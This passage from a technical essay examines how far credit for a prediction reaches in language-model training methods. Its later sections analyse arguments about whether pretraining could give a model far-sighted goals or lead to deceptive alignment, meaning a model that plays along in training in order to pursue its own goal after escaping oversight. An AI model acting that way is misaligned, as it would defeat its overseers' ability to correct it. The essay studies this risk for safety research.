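| Computation | Beyond the reach of sliding-window attention | No | No |
| Computation | Next window, through Transformer-XL's memory | Yes | No |
| Computation | Next window, through a recurrent state | Yes | Only if the code lets the gradient cross |

### What developers do in practice

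Open attention was standard when Zhao and colleagues published their experiments in early 2024. Document masking slowed training by only 4% in those experiments, though developers had argued that it would make training less efficient.

Meta used document masking for its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the masking had "limited impact" in standard pretraining but was important in continued pretraining on very long sequences. A window of 128,000 tokens can hold more than a hundred articles of 1,000 tokens each, so far more unrelated text can interfere with the model's predictions than in the 8,000-token windows Meta used earlier in training.

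DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of 2024, was an exception. In pretraining, DeepSeek packed documents into windows of 4,000 tokens without masking them from each other, so the span of a computation could run to the end of the window. In a later stage, where the model learned from example answers, DeepSeek masked packed examples from each other, so the span could run only to the end of the example. For DeepSeek-V4, the company switched to masking in pretraining too.

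Other recent reports mostly describe the same choice. *KORMo* (2025), which describes a Korean model, compared four kinds of mask on a small test model and adopted document masking after it scored 44.48% on average, against 43.38% for open attention. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports that masking made training about 2% slower for a small Tamil model. The Beam setup also uses masking. The *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) calls masking typical but describes deliberately leaving attention open between documents in different languages, so that the model can learn how the languages correspond.

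The best initial guess for a recent open model is that a computation's span ends with its document or window, whichever ends first. These reports are much weaker evidence about the leading closed models, whose developers generally don't publish such details.

### Later batches

An update can affect the losses on later batches, as the March prediction affected the June losses, and those batches can include other parts of the same document. Training on the first part of the 20,000-token document might teach the network something about Dr Okafor that lowers the loss on the second part a week later.

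To see why the first part gets no credit for this, let *w*0 be the weights before batch A, and let η be the size of the training step. With plain gradient descent, the weights afterwards are

*w*1 = *w*0 − η∇ℓA(*w*0)

Training then computes the loss on batch B with the weights *w*1 and finds how that loss would change if *w*1 changed. It treats *w*1 as given. To credit the computation on batch A for its effect on the loss on batch B, backpropagation would have to continue through this equation to *w*0, which requires differentiating a gradient. Some methods designed to improve learning itself do this, but ordinary pretraining doesn't.

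Most training software also uses momentum, which blends earlier gradients into later updates. The loss on batch A therefore continues to affect the weights after batch B, but momentum doesn't carry the loss on batch B back to the computation on batch A.

### Selection among checkpoints and runs

Developers can also use later losses to choose which weights to keep. When the loss on DeepSeek-V4 suddenly jumped, DeepSeek could return to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and discard the updates made between that checkpoint and the jump. The later loss then determined whether those updates were kept, although no gradient connected them. For Llama 3, Meta instead selected among mixes of data, training several small models on each candidate mix to predict how a large model would perform on it.

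Carlsmith describes a toy case of such selection. A developer has 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each, updates them after each game, and keeps the agent that does best in the final game. If an agent could play worse in early games to do better in the last one, selection would favor doing so, even if each update responded only to the game just played.

This pressure is usually weak compared with gradient descent. Choosing one of 1,000 agents provides at most about 10 bits of information, whereas each gradient step adjusts every weight in a direction calculated to lower the loss. Selection also works only if the candidates already differ in useful ways. Carlsmith thinks researchers' choices among training methods exert too little pressure to matter much when estimating the probability of scheming.

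### The cooperation test

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested learning methods that count only the present reward on the choice Carlsmith describes, between taking a point now (defecting) and helping the next day's agent (cooperating). In their version, the agent's reward depends on its present choice and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
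|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the immediate reward by 0.5 but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. A learning method passes the test if the agent learns to defect, because this shows that the later reward did not affect training.

Krueger and colleagues first tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that adjusts the probability of each action according to the reward that followed it. It passed almost every time. Carlsmith had wondered whether an agent that benefited from its own earlier cooperation might come to cooperate more. In this test, the agent can't see its previous choice and draws each new one from the same probabilities, so the benefit of earlier cooperation raises the reward equally whichever action the agent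 takes next. As long as the probabilities change slowly, that benefit cancels out on average, leaving only the advantage of defecting.

Q-learning gave a less reliable result. The agent estimated the value of each action by averaging the rewards it had received for it, and usually chose the action with the higher average. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time. When an agent mostly cooperates after cooperating and often defects after defecting, its averages mix the value of an action with the effects of the circumstances in which it tends to take that action. The agent always learned to defect unless Krueger and colleagues gave it an artificial memory of a bad outcome from defecting and started it as though it had just cooperated.

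Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still trained only on its present reward. With large populations and short intervals between replacements, the learners often cooperated, even when replacement happened after every step and was based only on the latest reward. The researchers suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step earlier, and so tends to be in a better position when replacement happens.

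Another of their tests resembles pretraining more closely. A model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes exactly zero at the next step and is easy to predict. A prediction just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the present squared error but lowers the error at the next step. Models trained with ordinary gradient descent didn't learn to exploit this, but they often did when population-based training was added.

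The gradient-descent result carries over well to pretraining, since it shows a model ignoring a benefit that training doesn't credit to its actions. A prediction on fixed text doesn't even have the influence that actions had in the test. The Q-learning result has no clear counterpart, because pretraining doesn't estimate an action's value by averaging the rewards that followed it.

The population-based result shows that selection can favor doing worse now to do better later, even when the gradient doesn't account for the later gains. But the effect depended on frequent selection within large populations, and each agent in the cooperation test had only one adjustable number controlling its choices. Developers don't normally train hundreds of copies of a large language model and replace the worst ones every few steps. If they did this on fixed text, selection might favor weights that made later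 learning faster, but it wouldn't favor steering.

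## Checking whether the model's own output returns as input

With teacher forcing, a prediction has a span of one token because the true text always supplies the next input. Some training methods change the inputs or the scoring, and the span then depends on whether the model's output affects later inputs and whether training assigns credit for later losses to that output.

One reason to change teacher forcing is that the true tokens can reveal too much of the answer. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan demonstrated this with a path-finding task in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*.

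### How the true tokens can hide the hard step

The task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several arms run outward from a start node. The model has to write out the arm that ends at a given goal. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) gives an example with three arms, 4→9→1→3, 4→8→2→7 and 4→5→10→6. The prompt contains only the nine separate connections, such as 8→2 and 4→5, in random order.

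The start is 4, the goal is 7, and the answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. The answer is easy to find by working backward, because only 2 leads to 7, only 8 leads to 2, and 4 leads to 8.

In the forward direction, the hard step is choosing 8 over 5 and 9. Teacher forcing makes the remaining steps trivial. When the network predicts the node after 8, its input already contains the 8, so it only needs to find the connection that starts there. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

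They argue that a network learns the shortcut quickly and can then learn the backward search only from the loss on the first node. The search takes several steps, and one wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, so a partly correct method barely lowers the loss.

To test this, they trained networks on 200,000 graphs and then gave them new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the percentage of paths that GPT-2 Large, a pretrained model, got completely right.

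| Training | 2 arms, 5 nodes per path | 5 arms, 5 nodes | 10 arms, 5 nodes | 2 arms, 20 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 48.9 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 49.2 |
| True answer hidden from the input | 99.9 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Answer written in reverse | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

With teacher forcing, the model did no better than picking an arm at random. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first node, the model followed that arm outward almost every time, whether or not the arm led to the goal.

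In the second row, the input had the same placeholder in place of every answer token, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph. It learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as we would expect if it were working backward. This method failed on the longest paths and mostly failed for smaller networks trained from scratch. Writing the answer in reverse made every step a simple lookup.

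None of this changes the span of a prediction, because the model's output never becomes an input in any of the three versions. With teacher forcing, the right answer also still gives the lowest loss. Guessing between two arms gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, on the first node, and solving the problem would reduce that to zero, but gradient descent doesn't find the solution. Gradients from later losses can reach the computation at the start node, but once the network can look up each later node from the true one before it, preparing those nodes in advance doesn't help.

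Frydenlund reproduced the failure in all 11 runs at each of four graph sizes. Networks that had to predict only the first node failed too, and Bachmann and Nagarajan found the same. The shortcut therefore doesn't make the first node harder to learn. That node is hard to learn because one token provides too little supervision for a search of several steps.

Frydenlund's later paper, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), shows that small changes make the task learnable. One is to hide some of the answer tokens in the input, or replace them with random nodes, while otherwise keeping teacher forcing. Suppose the path is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2 and the input hides the 12. To predict 6, the network can work back from 2 to 59 and then to 6, which is most of the search it needs to find 12. The random replacements don't come from the model, so its predictions still don't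 influence later inputs.

Frydenlund calls the claim that the failure shows next-token training is insufficient "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". But this remedy worked less well on larger graphs. The experiments also used new graphs for every batch, which *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes as easier than the original 200,000 fixed examples. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) again found that ordinary next-token training on the original kind of task gave accuracy no better than chance.

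Teacher forcing can fail to teach look-ahead, but the evidence doesn't show that this failure is common in pretraining. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that it also affects story planning, where an early event has to fit a later twist, but they didn't test this and say it is unclear whether it affects ordinary text generation. Models learn some look-ahead from ordinary text, as Hanna and Ameisen found when they studied how models choose between "a" and "an".

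### Scoring several upcoming tokens

Multi-token prediction gives the computation at each position more to predict. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) describes a version with one shared network and several output heads, each of which predicts a token at a different distance. With four heads, training at "thanks" in the textbook sentence works as follows:

1. The shared network reads the true text, "So long and thanks".
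2. The four heads predict "for", "all", "the" and "fish", without seeing any of those words.
3. Training scores each prediction against the true word and adds up the losses.
4. The gradients of all four losses flow back into the shared network. The next input is still the true "for".

With *N* heads, the loss at position *t* is

−Σ*n*=1…*N* log *p**n*(token *t*+*n* | tokens 1 to *t*)

Each prediction still affects only its own loss, even when its target is four tokens away. In the fruit example, the first head at "packed" does best by giving "a" its true probability of 0.60. The second head does best by giving 0.4 to the apple and 0.2 each to the pear, the peach and the banana. Shifting the first head's probability toward "an" wouldn't make the second head's task easier.

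In ordinary training, the loss on "fish" can reach the computation at "thanks" only through a later position that reads from it. With four heads, the loss also reaches that computation directly through the fourth head. The top layer of the shared network, which normally has a span of one token, now receives credit from the losses on at least four. The end point for lower layers stays the same if attention already reaches the end of the document. If a sliding window cuts attention off earlier, the extra heads can move the end point up to three tokens further.

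This pressure can improve planning while making next-token prediction somewhat worse. In *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 1.5 billion parameters and tested them on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 46.4% with next-token training to 58.9% with multi-token training that extended eight tokens ahead. With a four-token version of the same design, perplexity per byte on web text rose from 1.683 to 1.698. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026) compared 7-billion-parameter models, and the one trained only on the next token had the higher accuracy on seven of nine standard benchmarks. This resembles the earlier example with *u* and *v*, where a network with limited room gave up immediate accuracy to store information for later.

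Results differ on whether multi-token prediction helps with path-finding. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* that multi-token training consistently outperforms next-token training on such tasks. They prove that multi-token training leads a simplified two-layer transformer to attend to the goal first and then trace the path backward. But Zuhri and colleagues found that multi-token prediction failed on star graphs that their own method could solve. Their method trains the network to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear, which is easier than predicting which token will come at each future position.

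Czinczoll and colleagues propose training the network to predict its own activations several tokens later, so the target depends on the network as well as the text. The network could lower this loss by making its activations similar at every position, which would make them easy to predict but useless. A stop-gradient on the target blocks the direct route to this, because the loss then trains the prediction but cannot train the activations to be easier to predict. The researchers still thought the activations could collapse this way and tried a penalty against it, but the penalty made the models worse at general language tasks. Ordinary pretraining avoids this problem without a stop-gradient because its targets come from fixed text.

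### Feeding the model its own samples

A model that generates text has to continue from its own mistakes, which it never sees with teacher forcing. Scheduled sampling tries to prepare it for this. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced the method:

1. Before each prediction, the software flips a weighted coin.
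2. Depending on the result, the next input is either the true token or one that the software picks from the model's own prediction.
3. In both cases, the loss compares the new prediction with the original text.
4. As training goes on, the software uses the model's tokens more often.

In image captioning, this raised a standard measure of overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Always using the model's own tokens lowered the score to 11.2.

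A prediction can now influence later losses, because the token picked from it may become an input. But it gets no credit for that influence, because the gradient doesn't run back through the choice of token. Bengio and colleagues note that the gradient could do so, but leave that for future work. The incentivized episode of a prediction is therefore still one token. As before, credit reaches earlier computation through the recurrent network's internal state.

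Scheduled sampling nevertheless changes which predictions give the lowest loss. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, shows this for sequences of two symbols, and the fruit example can stand in for them. Suppose the software replaces the article half the time and draws the replacement from accurate probabilities, 0.60 for "a" and 0.40 for "an". A text that says "a pear" may then reach the network as "an", while the loss still asks for "pear". After "an", the best probability for "apple" becomes

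0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

The remaining 0.3 goes to "pear", "peach" and "banana", which never follow "an" in the texts. If the software always replaced the article, the best probability for "apple" would be 0.4 after both "a" and "an", so the network would do best to ignore the article.

Huszár concludes that the method's objective is improper, meaning the true probabilities don't minimize it. In the extreme case, the best model predicts each token from its position in the sequence and ignores the tokens before it. He suggests that stopping training early and other choices may have produced the good captioning result by luck. That explanation is speculative, but his derivation of the flaw is sound.

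The distortion in the fruit example comes from pairing inputs with continuations that don't belong to them, and it affects the prediction of the fruit. It isn't steering, because the best probability for "a" is still 0.60, the same as when the choice of article got no credit.

### Adding credit for the choice

Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment*, point out a problem with scheduled sampling, which doesn't use later errors to correct the model's earlier choices. Suppose the true sentence is "The cat purrs" and the model writes "The dog barks". Scheduled sampling raises the probability of "purrs" after "dog", which isn't what we want the model to learn. It would be better for the error on "purrs" to correct the choice of "dog".

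Choosing a single word blocks the gradient, because a small change in the scores usually doesn't change the choice. Goyal and colleagues instead feed in a weighted average of the vectors that represent the words, with by far the most weight on the highest-scoring word. A small change in the scores then changes the input slightly, so the gradient can pass through. In German-to-English translation, their best version scored 20.6 on the same kind of overlap measure, compared with 19.1 for teacher forcing and 19.9 for the better of two standard versions of scheduled sampling.

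When such an average becomes the next input, the incentivized episode of the prediction can run to the end of the sentence. The researchers wanted to correct mistakes that lead to further mistakes, but the gradient also favors making the present prediction less accurate if that lowers later losses by more than it raises the present one. Oesterheld's trick of hiding a Fibonacci number in the decimals of a prediction would now be worth learning, because the later computation receives the model's output.

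Two recent methods show how much depends on this choice in the code. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) fine-tunes a pretrained model on worked answers in two passes. The first pass reads the true text and produces predictions. The software converts these to averages of the same kind, then mixes them with the true tokens in random proportions to make the input for the second pass. A stop-gradient separates the two passes, and only the second has a loss. The first predictions therefore affect that loss but receive no gradient from it, like the saved activations in Transformer-XL. With a Gemma model of about two billion parameters, the method reached 49.3% accuracy on grade-school math problems, compared with 44.7% for teacher forcing and 46.4% for scheduled sampling.

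*AURAL* (2026), a method for speech models, also feeds samples from a first pass into a second one, but without a stop-gradient. The second pass's losses therefore also train the part of the network that produced the samples.

### Feeding back hidden states

Latent look-ahead training has the model work on several upcoming tokens before it commits to the next one. Its developers, a group at Apple, describe the procedure in *Thinking into the Future*:

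1. At a selected position, the network reads the true text so far. The software takes the top-layer activations, from which the model would normally predict the next token.
2. It appends these activations to the input as if they were another token and runs the network again. It repeats this several times, each time adding the newest activations.
3. In a final pass, the added states can attend to each other in both directions. The first predicts the next token, the second predicts the one after that, and so on.
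4. Training scores all these predictions against the true text, and the gradient runs back through every pass.

The group illustrates the idea with a small Sudoku in which the first empty cell could be a 1 or a 3. A later cell can only be a 3, so the first has to be a 1. The method solved 35.5% of full-sized puzzles, compared with 12.5% for ordinary training. A model with extra blank tokens, which gave it more computation but no training to look ahead, also solved 12.5%. The gain on mazes was much smaller, from 18.5% to 21.5%.

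During training, the software never picks a token from the added states, and the true text still supplies the ordinary inputs. A prediction therefore has a span of one token. The top-layer activations behind it have a much longer span because they return as input, affect the losses on several upcoming tokens, and receive gradients from all of those losses. Later tokens can also attend to the added states, so the span can extend to the end of the example.

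Because the text is fixed, the network can't use this loop to make an easier word come next. But it can learn to put information that later passes need, such as the extra Fibonacci number, into the activations it feeds back. The activations hold many numbers, so this doesn't have to make the current prediction worse.

### Rewarding a chain of reasoning

Reinforcement pre-training, which researchers at Microsoft proposed in 2025, has the model write out its reasoning before it predicts the next token of an ordinary text. For one position in a document, it works roughly like this:

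1. The model reads the true text up to that position.
2. It writes several separate chains of reasoning, one token at a time, each ending in a guess at the next token. Each reasoning token becomes part of the input for the ones after it.
3. A guess gets a reward of 1 if it matches the document and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Training makes the tokens in successful chains more likely and those in unsuccessful chains less likely.

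Suppose three of eight chains end in the right guess, so the average reward is 0.375. A simple version of the update weights every token in a successful chain by 1 − 0.375 = 0.625 and every token in an unsuccessful one by −0.375. The gradient doesn't need to pass through the choice of each token, because the reward determines whether the update makes that choice more likely.

The reasoning tokens and the guess therefore form one episode, which ends with the reward. A token near the start of the chain, along with the computation that produced it, gets credit for a guess that may come hundreds of tokens later. The model starts again from the true text at the next position, so the episode doesn't continue through the rest of the document.

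The argument that a prediction should match the true probabilities no longer applies within the chain, because the document contains no reasoning tokens to match. Training favors whichever reasoning tokens lead to a correct guess. The reward also favors always guessing the likelier word. In the fruit example, a model that always guesses "a" is right 60% of the time, while one that guesses "a" and "an" in their true proportions is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Some similar methods avoid this incentive by basing the reward on the probability the model assigns to the true token after reasoning.

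The Microsoft researchers reported that their method made a 14-billion-parameter model more accurate at predicting the next token. The model had already learned to write out its reasoning, so the experiment didn't replace ordinary pretraining from the start, despite the method's name.

### The methods compared

When a training corpus contains text written by earlier models, model output can also affect later inputs. But this happens only from one training run to another, and the new losses are not backpropagated to the old model's choices.

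| Method | Does the model's output affect later inputs? | Does credit return to that output? | Span of a prediction | Span of a computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | No | No | Its own token | To the last position that can use it |
| Multi-token prediction | No | No | Its own target, which may be several tokens ahead | As above, with direct credit from several tokens |
| Scheduled sampling | Yes | No | Its own token | To the end of the sequence, through the network's state |
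| Scheduled sampling with gradients through the choice | Yes | Yes | Up to the end of the sentence | To the end of the sentence |
| Soft teacher forcing | Yes, from the first pass to the second | No | None in the first pass, its own token in the second | None in the first pass, to the end of the example in the second |
| Latent look-ahead | Yes, as activations | Yes, to the activations | Its own token | Up to the end of the example, including for the top layer |
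| Reinforcement pre-training | Yes, within a chain of reasoning | Yes, through the reward | To the reward | To the reward |
| Earlier models' text in the corpus | Yes, between training runs | No | Set by the training method | Set by the training method |

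## Judging what this implies for goals beyond the episode

In ordinary pretraining, credit for a prediction stops after one token, and credit for a computation stops at the end of the document or window at the latest. This may seem to imply that a pretrained model won't have goals about anything later. *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, David Wheaton's entry in a 2023 Open Philanthropy essay contest, makes a detailed argument of this kind.

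Deceptive alignment is an older name for roughly what Carlsmith calls scheming, in which a model cooperates in training so that it can pursue its own goal once it escapes oversight.

### The less-than-1% argument

Wheaton's figure covers the whole of training, including later training on human feedback. His argument about pretraining has four steps:

1. The model's output for one token plays no part in computing or scoring the next, so the losses are independent. Training therefore gives the model no reason to do worse on the present word for the sake of a later one.
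2. A goal that reached slightly further ahead would compete with the present prediction and make it worse on average, so gradient descent should push against it.
3. Deception pays only if the model cares more about what happens after it escapes oversight than about everything before. Pretraining is long and fine-tuning follows it, so the goal would have to reach very far ahead. Gradient descent makes tiny changes, and a tiny extension of a short-term goal wouldn't make deception worthwhile.
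4. Knowing that it is a model in training doesn't help it predict web text, so pretraining is unlikely to teach it that.

The first step is right about predictions but wrong as a general statement, because the losses depend on earlier computation. When capacity is limited, training gives up some accuracy on the current word to prepare for later ones, though Wu and colleagues estimate this sacrifice at only about 0.02 nats per token in GPT-2.

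Correcting the mistake gives little more reason to expect long-term goals. The extra credit reaches only to the end of the window, and even a window of a million tokens contains nothing about what the model will do after training. Preparing for later tokens doesn't require a goal either, since a network can store the information that the previous token was "Dr" without having one.

The second step is more important, because it claims that training would actively remove longer-term goals.

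### Two predictors that training can't tell apart

The second step assumes that a model with a longer-term goal would make different predictions. Wheaton, commenting on a forum as DavidW, asks what it would mean to care about the future without giving up something in the short term for it. One answer is that it means being willing to give something up if that would help. A person who can't vote in an election may care a great deal about the result and still spend election day as an indifferent neighbor does, but they would act differently if they could vote.

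Teacher forcing puts a model in a similar position. Suppose two predictors have the same information about a text. The near-sighted one tries to minimize only the loss on the current token. The far-sighted one gives equal weight to that loss and all later ones, but knows that the true text will come next whatever it predicts.

After "For lunch she packed", both give "a" a probability of 0.60. For the near-sighted predictor, 0.60 gives the lowest loss on the article. The far-sighted one wants to minimize

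loss on the article + all later losses

and the second term is the same for every prediction it could make. Adding a constant doesn't change which prediction is best, so it also chooses 0.60. The two get the same loss on every text, and more training data won't separate them.

Training therefore penalizes steering, but it neither penalizes nor rewards caring about later losses when the model has learned that it can't affect them. Wheaton's argument shows that pretraining doesn't reward far-sighted goals about the model's predictions, but it leaves open whether the model has such goals.

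If what the two predictors cared about also guided their computation, the near-sighted one would store nothing for later tokens, and its total loss would be higher. In that sense, training does favor concern for later losses, but only up to the end of the window. A predictor that cares about every loss in the window would store the same things and make the same predictions as one that cares about every loss in the training run.

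A prediction does affect losses in later windows, because it contributes to a weight update. A far-sighted predictor that understood this might distort its predictions to influence the updates. The distortion would raise its current loss, so the gradient would push against it, as it does against any other steering.

The far-sighted predictor isn't a schemer, because its goal is low loss and it has no other goal to hide. A schemer would be a third kind of predictor, one with a different goal that predicts accurately so that training won't change that goal. It would also give "a" a probability of 0.60. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* makes the same point about training in general, where a model that only pretends to do the right thing behaves just like one that is trying to do it.

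Wheaton says that the only machine-learning models he has seen with unintended internal goals were toy cases, in which researchers deliberately made the unintended goal fit the training data perfectly. He doubts that this would happen by accident in a large model. On fixed text, however, it happens without anyone arranging it, because "keep this loss low" and "keep all losses low" fit the data equally well, at least as far as predictions are concerned. He is right that a goal that fits perfectly gives a model no reason to deceive anyone during training, but problems could arise later if the two goals then lead to different behavior.

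When the model generates text, a far-sighted predictor that knew its output would decide the next word would lower the probability of "a" from 0.60 to about 0.35, because "an" leads to a word that is easier to predict. This should make the model's text more predictable, but Cao and colleagues found that base models' own text was less predictable than human text. That is some evidence against far-sighted predictors that can tell when they are generating, although accumulating errors could hide a modest effect. It is not evidence against predictors that can't tell, since they would leave the probability at 0.60.

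### If the model slightly overestimates its influence

A real network might not be certain that its outputs change nothing. Suppose the far-sighted predictor gives 1% weight to the possibility that its output decides the next word. It then minimizes

−0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*) + 0.01 *q* ln 3

where *q* is again the probability of "a". The best value is about 0.597.

| Weight on its output mattering | Probability of "a" | Extra loss under teacher forcing, in nats |
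|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.597 | 0.000015 |
| 10% | 0.573 | 0.0015 |
| 100% | 0.350 | 0.129 |

For small weights, the extra loss is about 0.145 times the square of the weight, so a weight ten times smaller adds a hundredth as much loss. In a sample of 35,000 texts that contain the phrase, the share continuing with "a" would typically differ from 60% by about 0.3 percentage points through chance alone, which is as large as the shift in the prediction. Training could hardly correct a shift that small at a single phrase. A general tendency to steer would be easier to correct because it would affect many phrases and their gradients would add up, but the correction would weaken as the tendency shrank.

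The gradient corrects the tilt, which has two ingredients. One is how much the predictor cares about later losses relative to the present one, which we can call *c*. The other is the probability it gives to its output affecting them, *b*. The weight in the table is *c* × *b*, so for small weights the extra loss is about 0.145*c*²*b*². As each ingredient increases, this loss rises at the following rates:

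- for caring, 0.29*cb*²
- for the belief, 0.29*c*²*b*

With *c* = 1 and *b* = 0.01, the push to reduce the caring has a rate of 0.000029, and the push to correct the false belief is a hundred times as strong, at 0.0029. When *b* reaches zero, the push on *c* disappears, so a predictor that cares fully about the future stays that way.

This calculation treats caring and belief as quantities that gradient descent can adjust independently. In a real network, correcting one might also change the other, in either direction. But the calculation still shows that penalizing steering can leave a far-sighted goal in place and instead teach the model that it has no influence.

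### Goals that arise for other reasons

A far-sighted goal could survive pretraining, but something would have to produce it first. Carlsmith describes two routes to beyond-episode goals, which differ in their relation to training-gaming (deliberately aiming for whatever training rewards). On the first route, a model acquires the goal independently of training-gaming and may later realize that training-gaming would serve it. On the second, gradient descent creates the goal because the goal leads to training-gaming, which raises the reward.

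Carlsmith thinks that most stories about scheming follow the first route. The goal may appear before the model understands its situation. For example, Carlsmith's coin collector might come to want coins over all time because it has had few chances to trade present coins for later ones. The goal may also appear afterwards. An AI scientist might know for a while that it is in training without taking advantage of this, and then develop a desire to understand as much of the universe as possible, which would give it its first reason to play along.

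He expects such goals mainly because goals don't come with time limits by default. A model given five minutes to solve a math problem may still care whether someone solves it later. Making it indifferent to what happens after the five minutes would take extra work.

This reason is weaker for pretraining, and another of Carlsmith's examples helps to explain why. A model might care that its answer is honest without caring about anything the answer leads to. That goal concerns only the answer itself, so it needs no time limit. Accurate prediction is the same kind of goal, because once the next word is known, nothing that happens later can change how good the prediction was. A goal of keeping total loss low is different, because without a time limit it would cover all future losses.

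DavidW thinks that if pretraining creates a goal at all, the goal is more likely to be about predicting words from earlier words than about minimizing loss. His reason is that training software calculates the loss after the network has finished its computation, and the loss never appears in the network's input. That seems right, though it isn't decisive, because the network can read the actual word at the next position and could in principle keep track of how well it had predicted.

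A language model may not have goals in any useful sense. One commenter in the same discussion was generally confused about what it would mean for a language model to have them. The example of the two predictors doesn't settle whether a model has goals, because it assumes that each predictor cares about something.

Carlsmith also thinks beyond-episode goals could arise because limits a model learned in tokens or simulated steps may not correspond to calendar time once it acts in the real world. For pretraining, the obvious unit is the rest of the document. Suppose a model learned to prepare for later text in its document, and a developer then used it as an agent whose log of actions grew for several weeks. "The rest of the document" would include weeks of real events, even though the model's horizon in tokens hadn't changed.

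A third possibility is that a model starts with a tangle of heuristics and impulses and reflects on them until it settles on a long-term goal. Carlsmith compares this to people who adopt very long-term aims after studying ethics, but he doubts that they are good evidence about AI. Many people don't reflect in this way, and those who do often still choose short-term goals. Pretraining also gives a model little chance to reflect. Teacher forcing gives it the next word of someone else's text, so it can't write down a thought and continue from it, and any reflection would have to take place in its activations.

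Besides the penalty on goals that reduce reward within the episode, Carlsmith sees another obstacle to the first route. Developers can try to remove long-term goals before the model understands its situation. For example, they can offer it a choice between coins now and more coins later, and train it not to choose the later coins.

That remedy isn't available in pretraining, because a developer can't offer the model a trade between present and later losses when none of its predictions affects the later ones. For the same reason, training can't reward steering or expose a model that would steer if it could.

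A network that uses part of its computation on next month's losses still has less left for predicting the present token. Carlsmith describes a similar "speed argument" against expecting schemers, which is that training may penalize them for their extra reasoning. This could matter in pretraining because a transformer has only a fixed number of layers for each token. But the argument applies to goals that the network actively reasons about. A disposition that stayed inactive on almost every text would use very little capacity, so training would put only slight pressure against it.

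### Goals that training creates because they help

For the second route, Carlsmith imagines a model that developers are training to do science honestly and harmlessly. It has learned to satisfy its curiosity within the episode, which doesn't always earn the most reward. Gradient descent could raise the reward by correcting this goal directly. It could also do so by extending the curiosity far into the future, so that the model behaves well now to have more opportunities to satisfy it later.

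Gradient descent can only follow small changes that each improve performance, a difficulty Wheaton also raises. Suppose a model is halfway through a three-month pretraining run and expects another month of fine-tuning, so it expects to remain under oversight for about 75 days. If the value it places on an outcome halves with each day of waiting, anything after that is worth about 3 × 10⁻²³ of its value today. If the value halves every two days instead, the factor is still only about 5 × 10⁻¹². Even doubling the halving time, a far larger change than one training step would make, gives the model practically no additional reason to deceive anyone.

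Carlsmith gives the example of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. No tiny adjustment to his synapses would turn him into someone devoted to the distant future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule out the second route for this reason, because intuitions about what many small improvements can achieve are unreliable, as they were when people argued that eyes couldn't have evolved.

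A commenter on Wheaton's argument suggested that a model's horizon might jump, for example from the next token to the whole response, and then to all of its performance ever. DavidW replied that gradient descent would still require a tiny first step in that direction to improve performance on the current batch. This is a good answer to the claim that training would create the jump, but it doesn't rule out a jump that happens as a side effect of something else, which would belong to the first route.

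Pretraining makes the second route even harder, because log loss corrects inaccurate predictions directly. Suppose a network gives too much probability to grammatical sentences because of a crude preference for tidy text. Every ungrammatical sentence in the data then produces a gradient that lowers those probabilities. It would be very roundabout to get the same improvement by giving the network a goal that extends past the end of training, so that it suppresses its preference for strategic reasons.

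Carlsmith describes a case between the two routes. A long-term drive appears by chance in one part of a model and leads that part to training-game. Gradient descent then gives the part more of the model's resources because each addition raises the reward. In pretraining, the scheming part would have to predict text better than the circuits that training has shaped specifically for prediction, and it is hard to see where that advantage would come from.

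Wheaton's fourth step concerns situational awareness, a model's knowledge that it is a model in training. He argues that the benefit of deception cannot cause either this awareness or a long-term goal to start developing. If that benefit is proportional to the product of the two, increasing either one has no effect on it while the other is zero.

That argument fails if the model acquires one of them for another reason, and pretraining rewards learning about AI. The web contains a lot of text about how developers train language models, and predicting that text requires some knowledge of gradient descent. One commenter suggested that a model might learn how similar models work and infer that it works the same way. Another thought that even GPT-3 understood gradient descent well enough. DavidW agreed that pretraining supplies the basic concepts, but expected a model to need further training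 before it could apply them to itself.

He may be right about timing, but that is a weak basis for confidence as models improve. Once a model is aware of its situation, the argument against the second route depends on how far a short-term goal would have to extend. That argument doesn't apply to the first route, because the goal there may never have had a time limit.

### Whether deception would begin in pretraining

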